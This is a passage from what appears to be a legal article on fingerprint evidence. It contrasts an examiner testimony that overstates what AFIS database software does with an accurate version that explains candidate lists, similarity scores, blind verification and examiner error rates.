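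A judge can also ask prospective jurors about fingerprints, which the trial judge in *Lee* did not do. Shultz and Caroccia point out that four professors supporting Lee conceded that such questions could change how jurors see the evidence. Questioning each prospective juror individually could reduce that risk.

### Two accounts of the same search

Suppose that a search of a state database has produced a suspect from a single latent print. An examiner might describe it to the court like this:

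> "The AFIS algorithm searched millions of fingerprints and confirmed that the defendant was the source. I identified the print as the defendant's, and a second examiner independently verified the match."

This overstates the software's role, because AFIS only proposes candidates. It also presents the identification as a fact and leaves out what the second examiner knew. With invented details, an accurate statement could read:

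> "I marked 14 minutiae on the latent print and then searched a database of about six million people. The software returned 20 candidates and ranked the defendant first with a score of 2,310. The next candidate scored 1,150. The scores measure similarity and are not probabilities. I used the list to find people to compare, and I based my opinion on the ridges. I compared all 20 candidates, excluded 18 and could not reach a conclusion about one. In my opinion, the agreement strongly supports the view that the defendant's right index finger left the print. I would not expect to see this much agreement in a print from another finger, but that is my judgement and not a calculation, and I cannot exclude everyone else. A second examiner, who worked from unmarked images and did not know my conclusion or the defendant's rank, reached the same opinion. Examiners make mistakes. In a large American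 study, they wrongly identified 0.2 percent of pairs from different fingers. In a test of two very similar pairs, the rates were 16 and 28 percent. I do not know the rate for candidates from this database, and none of these figures is the chance that I am wrong in this case."
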